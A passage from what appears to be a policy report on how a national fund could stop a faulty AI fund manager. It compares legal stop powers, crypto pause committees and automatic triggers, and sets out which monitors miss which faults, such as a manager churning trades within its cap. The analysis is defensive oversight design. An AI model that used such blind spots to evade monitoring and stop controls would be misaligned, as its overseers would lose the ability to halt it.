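4. If the directors refuse, the Secretary files a secret petition with the federal district court in Washington. The firm can oppose it at a closed hearing.
5. The judge has 24 hours to rule. If the judge approves the petition or has not ruled by then, the FDIC takes over.

The US government could not use Title II to seize a national fund, because the law exempts governmental entities and covers only companies organised under US law. But Title II is a rare example of a law that requires several approvals and sets a deadline for the last one.

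### A judge with one day

A failing firm can run out of cash within a day. If the FDIC had to wait for a signed order, a judge who took a week could defeat the seizure without ruling against it, and the firm's lawyers would have good reason to file long arguments. Under Title II, the judge can block the seizure only by refusing it in writing, with reasons, so the seizure goes ahead if the judge does not rule. Under Section 12(k), by contrast, the stock market stays open if the President does not reply.

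The deadline limits judicial scrutiny. The U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking* lets the judge consider only whether the firm is a financial company and whether it is in default or in danger of it. Even on these questions, the judge can reject the Secretary's findings only if they are "arbitrary and capricious", so the judge asks whether they had a reasoned basis, not whether they were right. The judge cannot review the Secretary's claims that the failure would harm the wider economy or that no private buyer exists. A Secretary with an improper motive could stretch those two claims most easily, because they are forecasts rather than facts about the firm's accounts.

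The hearing is also secret, and anyone who recklessly reveals the petition faces up to five years in prison. The rule makes sense because news of a petition could start a run on the firm, but it also prevents creditors and shareholders from giving evidence. The judge hears only from the government, which chose when to file, and the firm, which may have had a few hours to prepare.

If a judge refuses the petition, the Secretary can correct it and file again immediately, and the law sets no limit on the number of attempts. If the judge refused after 20 hours and the Secretary filed a new petition four hours later, the judge would have to refuse again within 48 hours of the first filing to keep the FDIC out.

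The firm can appeal within 30 days, but no court can suspend the seizure during the appeal. If the firm wins, the FDIC may already have sold its main businesses. The receivership normally has to end within three years, though it can be extended. This time limit doesn't protect the firm, because the FDIC's task is to liquidate it. A short freeze of a fund would be easier to reverse, since the fund would still own its assets when the freeze ended.

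A law could also set the opposite default, so that a freeze took effect at once but lapsed after 24 hours unless a judge confirmed it. That would protect better against a wrongful stop, but a fund with a real fault might start trading again because the judge had not ruled in time.

### The weekend of 10–12 March 2023

The best public evidence of how fast such bodies can agree comes from a related procedure. On Friday 10 March 2023, California's banking regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank, the 16th-largest US bank, after customers rushed to withdraw their money. Most of its deposits were above the $250,000 insurance limit. The FDIC must normally deal with a failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least, which usually prevents it from protecting deposits above the limit.

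Congress allows an exception if the least costly method would seriously harm the economy or financial stability. Like Title II, the exception requires approval by two-thirds of each board and a decision by the Treasury Secretary in consultation with the President, but it does not involve a court. According to GAO's *Federal Deposit Insurance Act* (2025), a review by Congress's audit office, the process took "roughly 2 days". On Sunday 12 March, New York's regulator closed a second bank, Signature, and the Secretary invoked the exception for both.

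The formal vote at the FDIC was much shorter. The transcript, the FDIC's *Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2023), records that the board came to order at 5:03 p.m. on Sunday and adjourned at 5:17. Two of the five members were attending their first meeting. Staff presented the cases, nobody asked a question, and the motion passed. The Federal Reserve's board also voted unanimously, according to its *Systemic risk exception letters for Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank*.

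A 14-minute meeting could mean that the members merely approved what staff had prepared, or that they had settled their doubts earlier. The chairman said everyone had been able to read the papers beforehand, and the members had already agreed to change one "may" to "will". Staff did the time-consuming work of tracking withdrawals, speaking to companies and investors, and estimating what would happen if depositors lost money.

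Two days is probably close to the fastest these bodies could manage, because conditions were favourable. Everyone feared the same thing and faced the same deadline, the reopening of the banks on Monday. FDIC staff told the board that Signature might not have enough cash to last a full business day. Another bank, First Republic, had lost about $25 billion of deposits on Friday.

The decision also benefited the depositors, so they had no reason to fight it. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026) puts the losses the FDIC absorbed for them at $16.7 billion, which the agency must recover through a levy on banks. A freeze, by contrast, would have an opponent immediately. If two of the five FDIC members had voted no, the exception would have failed.

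Even two days would be far too slow for a trading fault. Knight lost about $10 million a minute, and at that rate two full trading days would cost $7.8 billion. People following a procedure like this could decide whether a stop should continue, but someone else would have to stop the trading first.

The approvals left a record that others could examine. GAO must review every use of the exception. In January 2025, 22 months after the decision, it concluded that the FDIC's actions had probably helped prevent further instability, although it could not tell what would have happened without them. According to the Congressional Research Service, a new law also requires a failed bank's regulator to report to Congress on its own supervision of the bank.

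### When one leader appoints everyone who must agree

The President chooses most of the people whose agreement Title II requires, so they are less independent than they appear. The President nominates the Federal Reserve's governors and the FDIC's board members, subject to the Senate's approval, and can dismiss the Treasury Secretary at any time. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the President can probably dismiss the FDIC's board members too. The governors are better protected from dismissal, and the judge, who has the least to decide, is the best protected.

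The two-thirds rule counts only members serving at the time, so vacancies lower the number of votes needed, as with the SEC's four-fifths rule. A full FDIC board of five needs four votes, while a board reduced to three needs only two.

Requiring several approvals makes an abuse harder to hide, even when it cannot prevent one. People appointed by the same President may still disagree, and each could later have to explain their vote to Congress. A President who wants an improper stop has to persuade or replace more people, and any one of them might object in public.

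Bodies appointed by different people can also make the same mistake if they rely on the same information. In March 2023, staff of the Federal Reserve and the FDIC gathered evidence together and gave the same six reasons for acting. That saved time, but it made the second board's vote a weak check on the first's analysis. If two officials must agree before a national fund is frozen, and both rely on one report from the minister's office, the second approval adds little.

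### Britain's three-month override of the central bank

Britain's Treasury has four legal powers to give orders to the Bank of England, and two of them differ greatly in their safeguards. The older of the two dates from 1946, when the government nationalised the Bank, and lets the Treasury give any direction it thinks "necessary in the public interest" after consulting the Bank's governor. The Treasury doesn't have to publish the direction or tell Parliament, and the direction need not expire. *Executive Override of Central Banks* (2020), a law journal article, says there is no known case of a government using this power, and in 2011 the finance minister said that none had.

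The *Bank of England Act 1998* gave the Bank independence over interest rates and removed monetary policy from the Treasury's general power to direct the Bank. Under section 19, the Treasury may now give directions on monetary policy only if it is satisfied that the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" both require them. It must consult the governor, issue the direction as a formal order and lay the order before Parliament.

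The order can take effect immediately. It lapses after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve it, and after three months even if they do. While it is in force, the Bank's legal objectives for monetary policy, including stable prices, do not apply.

The Treasury has apparently never used Section 19. According to *Executive Override of Central Banks*, there is no public sign that it seriously considered using it, even in the 2007–08 crisis. An order has to go before Parliament, so the Treasury could not have kept one secret for long. The public has to rely largely on ministers' word about whether the 1946 power has been used.

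The law does not define "extreme economic circumstances". During the debates on the bill, members of Parliament asked a Treasury minister to apply the phrase to the previous 25 years. She thought Britain's forced exit from Europe's exchange rate system in 1992 would not have qualified, but the effect of the Gulf War on oil supplies might have. The law requires only that the Treasury be satisfied, so a court would be reluctant to overrule it, which makes the expiry date a firmer limit than the wording.

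But the 28-day limit can take much longer than four weeks to expire, because the count stops while Parliament is dissolved for an election or suspended between sessions, and while either House is adjourned for more than four days. If the Treasury issues an order on the last day before Parliament dissolves and the new Parliament meets six weeks later, the order could last 70 days without a vote, covering the whole campaign. The law needs the three-month limit as well because that limit keeps running during an election.

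Section 19 also doesn't say whether the Treasury may issue a new order when the old one ends. A British court might reject a series of orders based on the same facts, as the US Supreme Court did with the SEC's ten-day suspensions, but a clearer law would settle the point in advance.

Requiring approval from both Houses of Parliament is a stronger check than a vote in either House alone. A government usually has a majority in the House of Commons and can expect to win there, but it usually has no majority in the House of Lords.

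### Why a public override can be better than none

*Executive Override of Central Banks* summarises the economist Susanne Lohmann's theoretical case for such a power. An independent central bank that concentrates on inflation may respond badly to a rare, large shock. Society can gain if the government can overrule the bank then, but only by accepting some political damage, such as from having to disclose what it has done. The prospect of that damage deters the government when the benefit of overruling the bank is small, but in a severe crisis the benefit is large enough to justify it.

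Britain's experience in 2007–08 fits this argument. The finance minister, Alistair Darling, asked whether he could use the 1946 power to direct the Bank's emergency lending. Officials told him it might be legal, but he decided against it because he thought a public row with the governor would be disastrous during a crisis. He expected the dispute to come out even though the law did not require publicity. Nobody can say whether overriding the Bank would have been a mistake.

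The argument is less reliable for a politically motivated freeze, because disclosure hurts a politician only if voters dislike what they learn. A minister who stops a national fund from selling shares in a popular employer before an election might want as much publicity as possible.

A narrow power can also protect ministers from unwanted requests. Members of Parliament repeatedly urged the Treasury to use its general power for minor purposes. In 1953, one wanted it to make the Bank replace banknotes faster so that the Queen's portrait would appear on them by her coronation. *Executive Override of Central Banks* found far less pressure to use the narrower powers. A minister with a broad power to stop a national fund could expect similar requests whenever the fund sold a well-known company's shares.

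### New Zealand's limits on directing its national fund

A state body called the Guardians of New Zealand Superannuation invests the New Zealand Superannuation Fund, which saves for future state pensions. Section 64 of the *New Zealand Superannuation and Retirement Income Act 2001* lets a minister give the Guardians directions about the performance the government expects, including risk and return.

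A direction may not conflict with the Guardians' duty to invest on a "prudent, commercial basis", and the minister may not give them any other kind of direction about the fund. The Guardians only have to take a direction into account, but they must tell the minister how they intend to do so and describe it in their annual report. An order to stop trading would probably be unlawful, because it is not an expectation about performance, and the Guardians would not have to obey it.

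Good Returns' *Cullen can give Guardians directions* (2002) reports that Michael Cullen, then finance minister, described the power more broadly before the Guardians were appointed, saying he could direct them on how to invest. A direction from May 2009 shows how a minister can influence investments within the present limits. The New Zealand Gazette's *Ministerial Direction Regarding the Government’s Expectation* (2009) records that the government expected the Guardians to identify and consider opportunities to hold more New Zealand assets. This expectation was subject to their commercial duty, so they could consider the opportunities and reject them all.

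The same minister recommends who sits on the Guardians' board, which might make the Guardians reluctant to refuse. The law limits this influence too. The minister must consult the other parties in parliament before recommending anyone, and can recommend only people put forward by a nominating committee, though the minister also sets up that committee.

The public could read the 2009 direction because the minister published it under the Crown Entities Act 2004, a general law on state bodies. Section 64 of the fund's law has no publication rule. The minister or the Treasury may also direct how the Guardians operate the fund's government bank accounts, and the fund's law exempts those instructions from the procedure in the section under which the minister published the 2009 direction.

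A minister who wanted to freeze the fund quietly could try to block payments from those accounts. The Guardians could reply that this was in effect an unlawful direction about the fund. Custodians would still hold the fund's shares, but it might struggle to pay for new investments during the dispute. The Guardians also need the finance minister's approval to borrow or to hold instruments that could create a debt for the fund, which include many derivatives. By refusing approval, the minister could restrict part of the fund's trading without issuing a direction.

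New Zealand's limits on the minister protect against a wrongful stop but raise the risk that a necessary one is missed. If the Guardians used an AI manager and failed to notice that it was broken, a minister who found the fault could warn them but not order a stop. The law lets the Guardians appoint outside investment managers on any terms they choose, so they could put a right to stop the AI in the contract.

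### What each safeguard prevents

| Safeguard | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Several approvals | One official stopping the fund alone | One leader controls everyone who must agree, or they agree too late |
| Court deadline | A judge's delay defeating a needed stop | A weak case succeeds because the judge ran out of time |
| Publication | A secret stop | A minister orders an improper stop that voters like |
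| Expiry | A stop that continues because nobody ends it | A short stop does its harm before it lapses, or a new order replaces it |
| Commercial duty | A direction that sacrifices the fund's returns | The minister uses another power, such as control of a bank account |

These safeguards differ in how much they delay a needed stop. Requiring several approvals always delays it, because they must come before the stop takes effect. Publication and expiry come afterwards, so a Section 19 order can take effect on the day the Treasury makes it. A deadline on a court's ruling limits the delay, but even 24 hours would be too long for a fund losing money every minute.

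When a stop lapses, a faulty AI manager could resume trading, which is also the drawback of Cboe's self-resetting block. A law can avoid this by separating the minister's order from the decision to restart the AI. When the order expired, the fund's own managers could decide whether to restart the AI, and staff could keep trading under the fund's ordinary rules until they were satisfied that it worked.

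## Pause committees in crypto: Lido's expiring switch and Balancer's expired one

Two crypto services, Lido and Balancer, put an end date on the power to pause. The British Treasury's power to give the Bank of England orders on monetary policy has no end date, though each order lapses after three months. Lido gave a committee a pause switch that it could use only once and that expired within a year even if nobody used it. Balancer could pause its pools of customers' money only for a set period after releasing the code. On 3 November 2025, thieves took more than $100 million, mostly from pools that nobody could pause any longer.

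A smart contract is a program on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep. It can hold money and pay it out under fixed rules without anyone's approval. According to Balancer's *Multisig*, nobody can change Balancer's core contracts after release, so the developers have to write any pause into the code beforehand.

### A switch that works once

Lido pools its customers' ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and earns rewards by using it to help run the network. Holders of Lido's token, LDO, vote on changes to its contracts. A vote takes several days, and a thief who found a flaw could steal funds before it ended. So in 2023 Lido introduced GateSeal, a switch that lets a small committee immediately pause certain contracts, including the one customers use to withdraw their ether.

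The committee works under a k-of-n rule, which means that at least k of its n members must agree. Lido's *Emergency Brakes* lists six members and requires three signatures. A committee that could block withdrawals for as long as it liked would have a hold over every customer, and Lido's *GateSeal*, the technical documentation, calls such a power "utterly reckless". Lido limited it in three ways:

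- The committee can use each switch only once.
- An unused switch expires on a set date, at most a year after Lido creates it.
- Lido sets the length of the pause in advance, up to a maximum of 14 days.

The contracts resume automatically when the pause expires. Token holders can vote to end the pause early or extend it, and only they can issue a new switch. Three dishonest members could therefore block withdrawals for two weeks at most, and after that they could not threaten customers with another pause.

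Lido based the length of the pause on how long its voters need to react. The first switch paused contracts for 6 days. *GateSeal Renewal for 2025-2026* explains that when Lido proposed longer voting periods, it also proposed a pause of twice the voters' reaction time plus one day. A vote would take five days, so the pause became 11 days, long enough for a second vote if the first failed.

GateSeal went unused for three years, so the best evidence of the committee's speed is a drill in June 2024. Members took 25 minutes to complete a simulated pause, according to Four Pillars, a crypto research firm.

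Only a vote could prolong a pause, with one exception. Lido had given customers a way to delay the token holders' decisions, so a pause might have run out while a repair was held up by such a dispute. According to *Lido V2 GateSeal Committee*, five of the same six committee members could then make the pause indefinite. It would last until Lido's voters lifted it. The limit on the pause was therefore weakest when customers and token holders disagreed, which is also when each side would have most reason to pressure the committee.

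### Why Lido gave up the expiry date

Every renewal meant deploying a new switch, having it checked and holding two votes. Lido's developers had made this inconvenient on purpose, to push token holders towards a permanent solution, but the old switch could also expire before the new one was ready. Four Pillars reports that Lido finished the 2024 renewal only days before the deadline.

Low turnout added to that risk. A binding vote needs 50 million LDO in favour, and Lido's votes often clear that figure by only a few million, according to The Block's *Lido DAO votes to enable dual governance, giving stakers veto power*. One vote reported in the forum thread *Renew GateSeal for the Withdrawal Queue and Validator Exit Bus Oracle* passed with 50.1 million LDO in favour and 36 against. It would have failed if the holders of 110,000 of those tokens had not voted.

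Lido's *Transition from GateSeals to CircuitBreaker* records that token holders approved a replacement called CircuitBreaker in May 2026, by 54.3 million LDO to none. Despite its name, it does not start automatically, and the same committee still has to decide when to use it.

| | GateSeal | CircuitBreaker |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures needed | 3 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Length of a pause | 11 days | 21 days, which token holders can change to between 5 and 60 |
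| Number of uses | One for the whole group of contracts | One for each contract |
| When an unused power ends | On a fixed date within a year | When token holders remove it, or when the committee misses its yearly check-in |
| Who can restore it | Token holders | Token holders |

The 21 days allow for two five-day votes, a four-day wait before the decision takes effect, and a week to investigate and prepare. Allowing one use per contract fixes a flaw in GateSeal, where a committee that paused two of eight contracts could not pause the other six later.

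The yearly check-in is a test transaction, which Lido's *CircuitBreaker* calls a "heartbeat". A committee that misses it loses its power to pause and can't renew that power alone. The check-in is a better test of readiness than an expiry date because it shows that enough members can still sign, though it doesn't show that anyone is watching the contracts day and night.

The change also means that token holders must vote to remove CircuitBreaker, whereas GateSeal lapsed unless they voted to keep it. With turnout so close to the minimum, they might struggle to remove a committee they no longer trust. This risk is limited because a committee that misuses the switch immediately loses its power over that contract. But the committee also loses that power after a false alarm. If token holders repair the contract and forget to reappoint the committee, the contract will resume without a switch.

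### The theft from Balancer

Balancer is an exchange made of smart contracts. Customers deposit tokens in pools, and traders pay a fee to swap tokens against those pools. Balancer could pause the main contracts of its second version, v2, only during the first three months after release. Balancer's *Emergency Pause* promised that v2 would become "unstoppable" after that.

Balancer made the promise so that customers would not have to depend on the goodwill of whoever might control it years later. But its developers also assumed three months would be enough to find any serious flaw. It took more than two years for one to appear, and Balancer's *Vault Constants (defined in code)* calls the assumption "hopelessly naive in retrospect".

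Each type of pool also had its own pause window. After a 2023 theft from pools, some of which it could not pause, Balancer gave a new type, Composable Stable v6, a four-year window. It could not extend the window for existing v5 pools, which still held customers' money in November 2025.

The code for both types rounded a number in the wrong direction in some swaps, and thieves made many swaps so that the tiny errors added up. The times below are in UTC.

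| Time on 3 November | Event |
|---|---|
| About 07:40 | The attack begins, according to Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025) |
| 07:46 | The security firm Hypernative detects it |
| 08:06 | Emergency controls start for the v6 pools |
| 08:07 | The v6 pools are at a standstill |
| 10:12 | Bloomberg publishes researchers' warnings that money is still leaving |

The detection time comes from Balancer's preliminary report, as relayed by PANews. Crypto Radar News (2025) gives the total theft as $116.6 million. Outside estimates reached $128 million, the figure in Bloomberg's *Hack Drains Over $100 Million From Crypto Protocol Balancer* (2025). According to ForkLog, the pause saved the v6 pools from heavy losses, while the v5 pools lost the most.

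An open pause window would not have saved all the money in the v5 pools. The pause came about 27 minutes after the attack began, and pausing could not recover what the thieves had already taken. But if money was still leaving two hours later, as the researchers warned, a pause would probably have prevented part of the loss.

Some old pools were still untouched after the first thefts. Since nobody could pause them, Balancer and the security firm Certora used the flaw themselves to empty several before a thief could. They recovered about $4.1 million this way, according to Xeonus and 0xDanko, in *[BIP-892] Distribution of Rescued Funds from Balancer v2 November 3rd 2025 Attacks*.

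### Other people's stops

Other organisations used their own powers to try to recover the stolen money. Berachain, one of the affected blockchains, halted its whole network, according to CertiK's *Balancer Incident Analysis*. StakeWise, which had issued some of the stolen tokens, destroyed about $19 million of them in the thieves' wallets. On another network, Sonic, the thieves got round a freeze on $3.3 million and moved the money. The Block's *Balancer plans to distribute $8 million in recovered funds* (2025) puts the total salvaged at roughly $28 million.

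These stops were much blunter than a pause on one type of pool. Berachain halted its whole network, including for people who didn't use Balancer. A company that can destroy tokens in a thief's wallet may be able to do the same to an honest customer. Balancer had let its narrow pause power expire to protect customers from interference, and in the emergency those customers depended on broader powers held by others.

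### What should expire

Lido and Balancer were both guarding against a committee that stops the system for its own ends or because someone has bribed or threatened it. Lido's main protection is a time limit on each pause, so customers know the longest they will have to wait, whatever the committee's motives. The committee also can't simply start another pause when one ends.

Balancer protected customers from misuse of the pause by making the power to pause expire. Until it expired, individual pauses had no short time limit. In v3, its newest version, Balancer could in theory pause the central contract, the Vault, soon after release and leave it paused for about four and a half years, including the extra six months that the code allows for repairs. Once the pause window closes, customers no longer risk a wrongful pause, but Balancer also can't pause the Vault when a flaw puts their money at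 risk.

An expiring power makes the most sense when the danger is temporary too. Balancer treated its three months as a trial period for new code, which was not enough because flaws can also appear in older code. If a system will run for decades, the power to stop it has to last as long as the system does or be renewed in time. But renewal can become a habit. Lido has another set of emergency powers, designed as temporary, that were due to end in June 2026. *Extend Dual Governance Emergency Protection for one additional year* proposed keeping them until June 2027 with the same committees and voting thresholds.

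Balancer has since limited what a pause can block, which protects customers better than expiry does. On v2, a hostile committee could have trapped customers' money by pausing a pool and not switching on the mode that lets them withdraw. On v3, anyone can switch on that mode during a pause. Customers can then withdraw even if the committee objects, so a long-lasting power to pause is much less dangerous. Lido can't copy this fully, because its committee may need to stop withdrawals too.

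The theft also made people more willing to grant the power to pause. Hypernative proposed that Balancer let it pause v3 pools and vaults directly, citing its success with the v6 pools. This could save minutes in the next attack, but it would also let a private supplier stop the exchange. Hypernative sells monitoring, so it has a commercial interest in recommending more of it.

### Where the comparison with a national fund breaks down

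Lido's limits are in public code, which the committee can't reinterpret. A minister whose power to stop a fund had lapsed might claim that another law still allowed it, and the fund would have to go to court. But a parliament can restore a lapsed power by passing a law, whereas Balancer had no way to reopen the v5 window.

The committees also face an easier decision than anyone overseeing an AI fund manager would. When a pool pays out money that its rules should have kept in, almost everyone agrees that something is wrong. When an AI manager sells bank shares before an election, the sale may be a malfunction or a good investment decision. Three members who can recognise a theft in 25 minutes might argue for weeks about which it was.

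Neither committee acts on behalf of citizens. Lido's token holders vote in proportion to the tokens they own, and its customers chose to deposit their money and can take it elsewhere. Citizens who distrust whoever holds the switch over a national fund can't withdraw their share. Nobody ever triggered GateSeal in earnest, so we can't tell from its record whether six people would resist a government that wanted them to use it.

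## Automatic triggers or human judgement for a national AI fund manager

In the cases described so far, the quickest human stop came 14 minutes after the error, and the slowest came 17 months after the most profitable day of the trading it targeted.

| Who stopped | What the stop reached | Time to the stop | Who could lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight, 2012 | One order router | 45 minutes after the market opened | Knight |
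| Citigroup trader, 2022 | One basket of orders | 14 minutes after it began trading | Citigroup |
| Robinhood, 2021 | Customers' purchases of GameStop and several other shares | About 4 hours after the clearing house's demand | Robinhood |
| CME's automatic pause, 2010 | Everyone's trading in one futures contract | 13 minutes after the large sale began | No one had to, because it ended after 5 seconds |
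| LME managers, 2022 | Everyone's nickel trading | Almost 3½ hours after staff switched off the price bands | The LME, which reopened after 8 days |
| India's regulator, 2025 | Four Jane Street companies | 17½ months after their most profitable day | The ban lapsed when Jane Street paid a deposit |
| US Commerce Department and Anthropic, 2026 | Two Claude models, for all customers | About 9 hours after a government phone call | The Commerce Department |
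| Norway's parliament, 2025 | The oil fund's ethical exclusions | 3 days from motion to new rules | The finance ministry |
| Lido's committee, 2024 | Customers' withdrawals, in a drill | 25 minutes | Token holders, or the expiry date |

The times are measured from different starting points because some of these stops did not follow a trading error. Robinhood was short of money, and Norway's parliament disliked the likely results of its own rules. The trading errors are a better guide for a fund. They suggest that people need between about 15 minutes and several hours to intervene, and even Citigroup's 14 minutes depended on luck.

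A fund can limit the damage by shortening the delay with an automatic trigger or by reducing the amount its AI manager can lose per minute.

### Choosing a slower rate of loss

Loss = rate of loss × delay

Knight lost $460 million from 45 minutes of trading, or roughly $10 million a minute, though the total includes what it lost getting rid of the unwanted shares afterwards. A broker that handles customers' orders can't trade much more slowly, but a long-term fund can.

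A turnover cap limits the value of the assets that a manager may replace in a day. The most that a faulty manager can lose on its trades is then roughly:

Daily loss = value of the fund × turnover cap × cost of bad trades

For a $2 trillion fund whose bad trades cost 1% of their value, the cap makes a large difference:

| | Cap of 0.1% a day | Cap of 5% a day |
|---|---|---|
| Assets replaced in a day | $2bn | $100bn |
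| Loss in a day | $20m | $1bn |
| Loss per minute of a 6½-hour trading day | $51,000 | $2.6m |
| Loss in five trading days | $100m | $5bn |
| Time to replace a tenth of the fund | 100 trading days | 2 trading days |

A week of committee debate could cost the fund 0.005% of its value under the lower cap and 0.25% under the higher one.

The 1% figure may be too low. Citigroup lost about 3.4% of the value of the shares it sold by mistake, and Knight lost about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions. At 7%, the daily losses in the table become $140 million and $7 billion. A fund that traded patiently should lose a smaller percentage than these two firms, which traded in a rush, but selling $100 billion of shares in a day would also be rushed.

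A low cap also slows trades that the fund needs. In the earlier example, a $2 trillion fund had to move $168 billion from bonds into shares after its shares fell by 40%. The fund was then worth $1.44 trillion, so a daily cap of 0.1% would have spread the purchases over 117 trading days. Staff should therefore carry out such rebalancing under its own rule, outside the AI manager's allowance. Ordinary software can calculate how much trading the rule requires and reject anything beyond that amount.

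The fund should set the cap as a share of its own value. The algorithm behind the sale of May 2010 had a limit based on market volume, so it sold faster as its own sales helped raise that volume. The fund also needs an hourly cap alongside the daily one, because otherwise a faulty manager could spend the whole $2 billion on one company's shares in a minute.

The cap has to be in software that the AI manager can't change, and it has to apply before orders are divided among brokers, because each broker sees only its own part. Academic designs offer little help. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) examined 15 published designs for trading agents built on large language models. Seven had released their code, and none of those enforced a position or loss limit outside the model. One paper described a risk-control component that was missing from its code. These are research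 prototypes that cannot send orders, so the lack of limits becomes dangerous only when someone connects one to a brokerage account.

### What each trigger misses

A limit on order size can catch a typing error, but not a program that repeats small orders. Knight's router traded 397 million shares in 4 million trades, or about 100 shares at a time. According to the SEC, Knight also rejected orders priced more than 9.5% away from the best price in the market. That limit could not catch faulty orders at ordinary prices, and it did not apply to the 212 orders that set off the fault because they arrived before the market opened. Knight lacked a control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. A fund could similarly compare what its manager decided to buy with what it has bought.

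A turnover trigger works regardless of order size, but it misses bad trades within the allowance and a manager that has stopped trading when it should be active.

A concentration limit restricts how much of the fund can be invested in one company. It would not catch a manager that puts 1% of the fund into each of 30 companies that all depend on the same customer. A holding can also exceed the limit without any trade, because its share price has doubled, so the limit should block further purchases and not force a sale.

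To detect slow drift, the fund can measure its distance from its benchmark index. One common measure adds up the differences between the fund's weights and the benchmark's, ignoring plus and minus signs, and halves the total:

Distance = ½ × sum of |weight in the fund − weight in the benchmark|

If the benchmark has 70% in shares and 30% in bonds, and the fund has 60% and 40%, the fund is 10% away from the benchmark, or $200 billion. Under a 0.1% daily turnover cap, a manager starting at the benchmark would need about 100 trading days to reach that gap. But a manager that bought and sold the same shares every day would stay close to the benchmark while losing $20 million a day, or $5 billion a year. It would also stay within the cap, so the fund also needs an alarm for a manager that uses most of its allowance every day.

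A program can easily recognise and reject some corrupted data, such as a price of minus one, which misled Citigroup's trader, or a price that has not changed for an hour in a busy market. False news is harder to recognise. Wang and Saxena gave three language models a position of 300 shares and an unsourced report that the company was under investigation. GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77% of cases, and DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time. Almost every sale covered the whole position.

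The researchers then let the agents of 400 simulated investors act on these decisions in a model market, and the price fell by an average of about 9.6%. When the agents had to wait for a second source, the fake report had no effect, because the experiment did not supply one. Real hoaxes can be more convincing. In 2013, hackers posted a false report from the Associated Press's own Twitter account, so a program that checked only the source's name would probably have accepted it. Testing a model on famous hoaxes can be misleading. When Gemini read the original 2013 message, which named Barack Obama, it often recognised the hoax and sold in 28% of cases. When the researchers replaced his name with "the President", it sold in 96%.

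A long-term fund can protect itself from false news by waiting, which a fast trader cannot do. In 2000, a fake press release cut the market value of one company, Emulex, by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. A rule barring the manager from acting on news until the next day would defeat most hoaxes of this kind and would rarely cost a long-term investor much.

The last candidate is disagreement between independent models. A second model receives the same information and proposes its own trades, and a large difference pauses the first. But models can make the same mistakes. Wang and Saxena cite a study in which ten AI forecasters were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. In their own experiment, all three models usually sold in response to the fake investigation, so a comparison would often have raised no alarm. When prices fell without any headline, Luna did not react, DeepSeek sometimes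 sold and Gemini sometimes bought, so the same comparison could have interrupted trading when no false information was involved. The comparison would have been more useful against the 2013 hoax, because Luna nearly always held its shares, and its stated reason was usually that the report needed confirmation.

### Why a market crash is a poor trigger

A fall in the whole market is weak evidence that the AI manager is faulty, although it is easy to measure and comes when ministers are under most pressure to act. A fund that keeps a fixed proportion of its money in shares should buy during a crash. In the earlier example, missing those purchases cost $112 billion when prices recovered. Market-wide triggers can also make traders rush to sell before a halt.

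Price triggers can still be useful if the pauses they impose are very short. Wang and Saxena tested a rule that froze the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute. With the rule, the market's average fall after the fake headline shrank from about 9.6% to 1.1%. The agents in this simulation tended to panic-sell, and the freeze gave other buyers in the market time to act. A national fund could apply the same rule to its AI manager's sales.

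A loss relative to the benchmark is a better trigger for a longer pause. If the benchmark and the fund both fall by 20%, the manager has probably done nothing unusual. If the fund falls by 1% on a day when the benchmark rises, someone should find out why.

The fund can set the threshold from the manager's ordinary record. Suppose the yearly difference between the fund's return and the benchmark's has a standard deviation of 1 percentage point. If the daily differences are independent, their standard deviation is 1/√250, or 0.063 points. A trigger set at three times that would fire after a one-day relative loss of 0.19 points, or $3.8 billion. Under a normal distribution, a sound manager would lose at least that much on about 0.13% of days. Markets produce more extreme days than a normal distribution predicts, so the true figure would probably be higher.

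### How often ten good triggers stop a sound manager

A trigger that is wrong on 0.1% of days seems very reliable. Over 250 trading days, it has a 22% chance of stopping a sound manager at least once. If a fund has ten such triggers and they are independent, there are 2,500 chances a year for a false stop:

1 − 0.999^2,500 ≈ 0.92

The fund would have a 92% chance of at least one false stop a year, and could expect two or three. Cutting that chance to 10% would require each trigger to be wrong only once in about 95 years, which no fund could check from experience.

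Requiring two triggers to fire on the same day would cut the chance of a false stop to about 1% a year. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a turbulent day can set off several triggers at once. The fund would also miss any fault that only one trigger can detect, such as the AI buying and selling the same shares every day.

The alternative is to loosen the limits. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, the ten-minute freeze interrupted 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times per calm hour, or about four times a trading day. With a looser threshold, this fell to 0.2 times per hour, and the controls still prevented crashes. But a fund that chooses its limits by testing them on past prices can easily fit them too closely to those prices. Xia and colleagues found that only 50 of the 80 trading systems in their core group reported a test that properly separated earlier and later data.

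False alarms also change how people respond to real ones. Suppose the AI manager has one real fault every ten years, and the triggers catch it. Over the same period, the triggers would also produce about 25 false stops, so only about one alarm in 26 would be real. After investigating 20 false alarms, staff might well restart the manager without looking closely at the next alarm.

Whether such an alarm justifies a full pause depends on what each error costs. Let p be the chance that the alarm is real, L the daily loss from a faulty manager and C the daily cost of pausing a sound one. A pause is worthwhile if:

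p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + L)

If the AI normally beats the index by 0.5% a year, pausing it costs at most $40 million per trading day. Under the 0.1% turnover cap, L is $20 million, so the alarm would need a 67% chance of being real to justify a pause. Under the 5% cap, L is $1 billion, and a chance of about 4% is enough. The lower cap therefore gives people time to investigate before pausing the AI.

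This result depends heavily on the assumptions. The fund's existing holdings keep earning during a pause, so a pause might cost only $4 million a day. If bad trades also lose 7%, as Knight's did, a 3% chance of them would justify a pause even under the lower cap.

### The case for automatic triggers

An automatic trigger works at 4 a.m. and does not depend on anyone's courage, which could have helped in the London nickel market. Clifford Chance's *FCA LME Fine Highlights Disorderly Market Control Weaknesses* (2025) notes that the FCA did not need to decide whether the exchange's price bands would have been sufficient if they had worked properly. It adds that the exchange later introduced a daily limit of 15% from the previous close. On 8 March 2022, that limit would have stopped the price at about $55,300 a tonne. Nickel passed this level before 4:49 a.m. and later reached $101,365.

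An automatic stop also has a recorded cause. In January 2021, several brokers restricted trading within the same few days. According to The Trade, SEC staff found that some were reacting to the clearing house's demands and others had run out of capacity. Customers could not easily tell which reason applied to their broker. If a fund publishes which limit its manager crossed, people have less reason to be suspicious of the stop.

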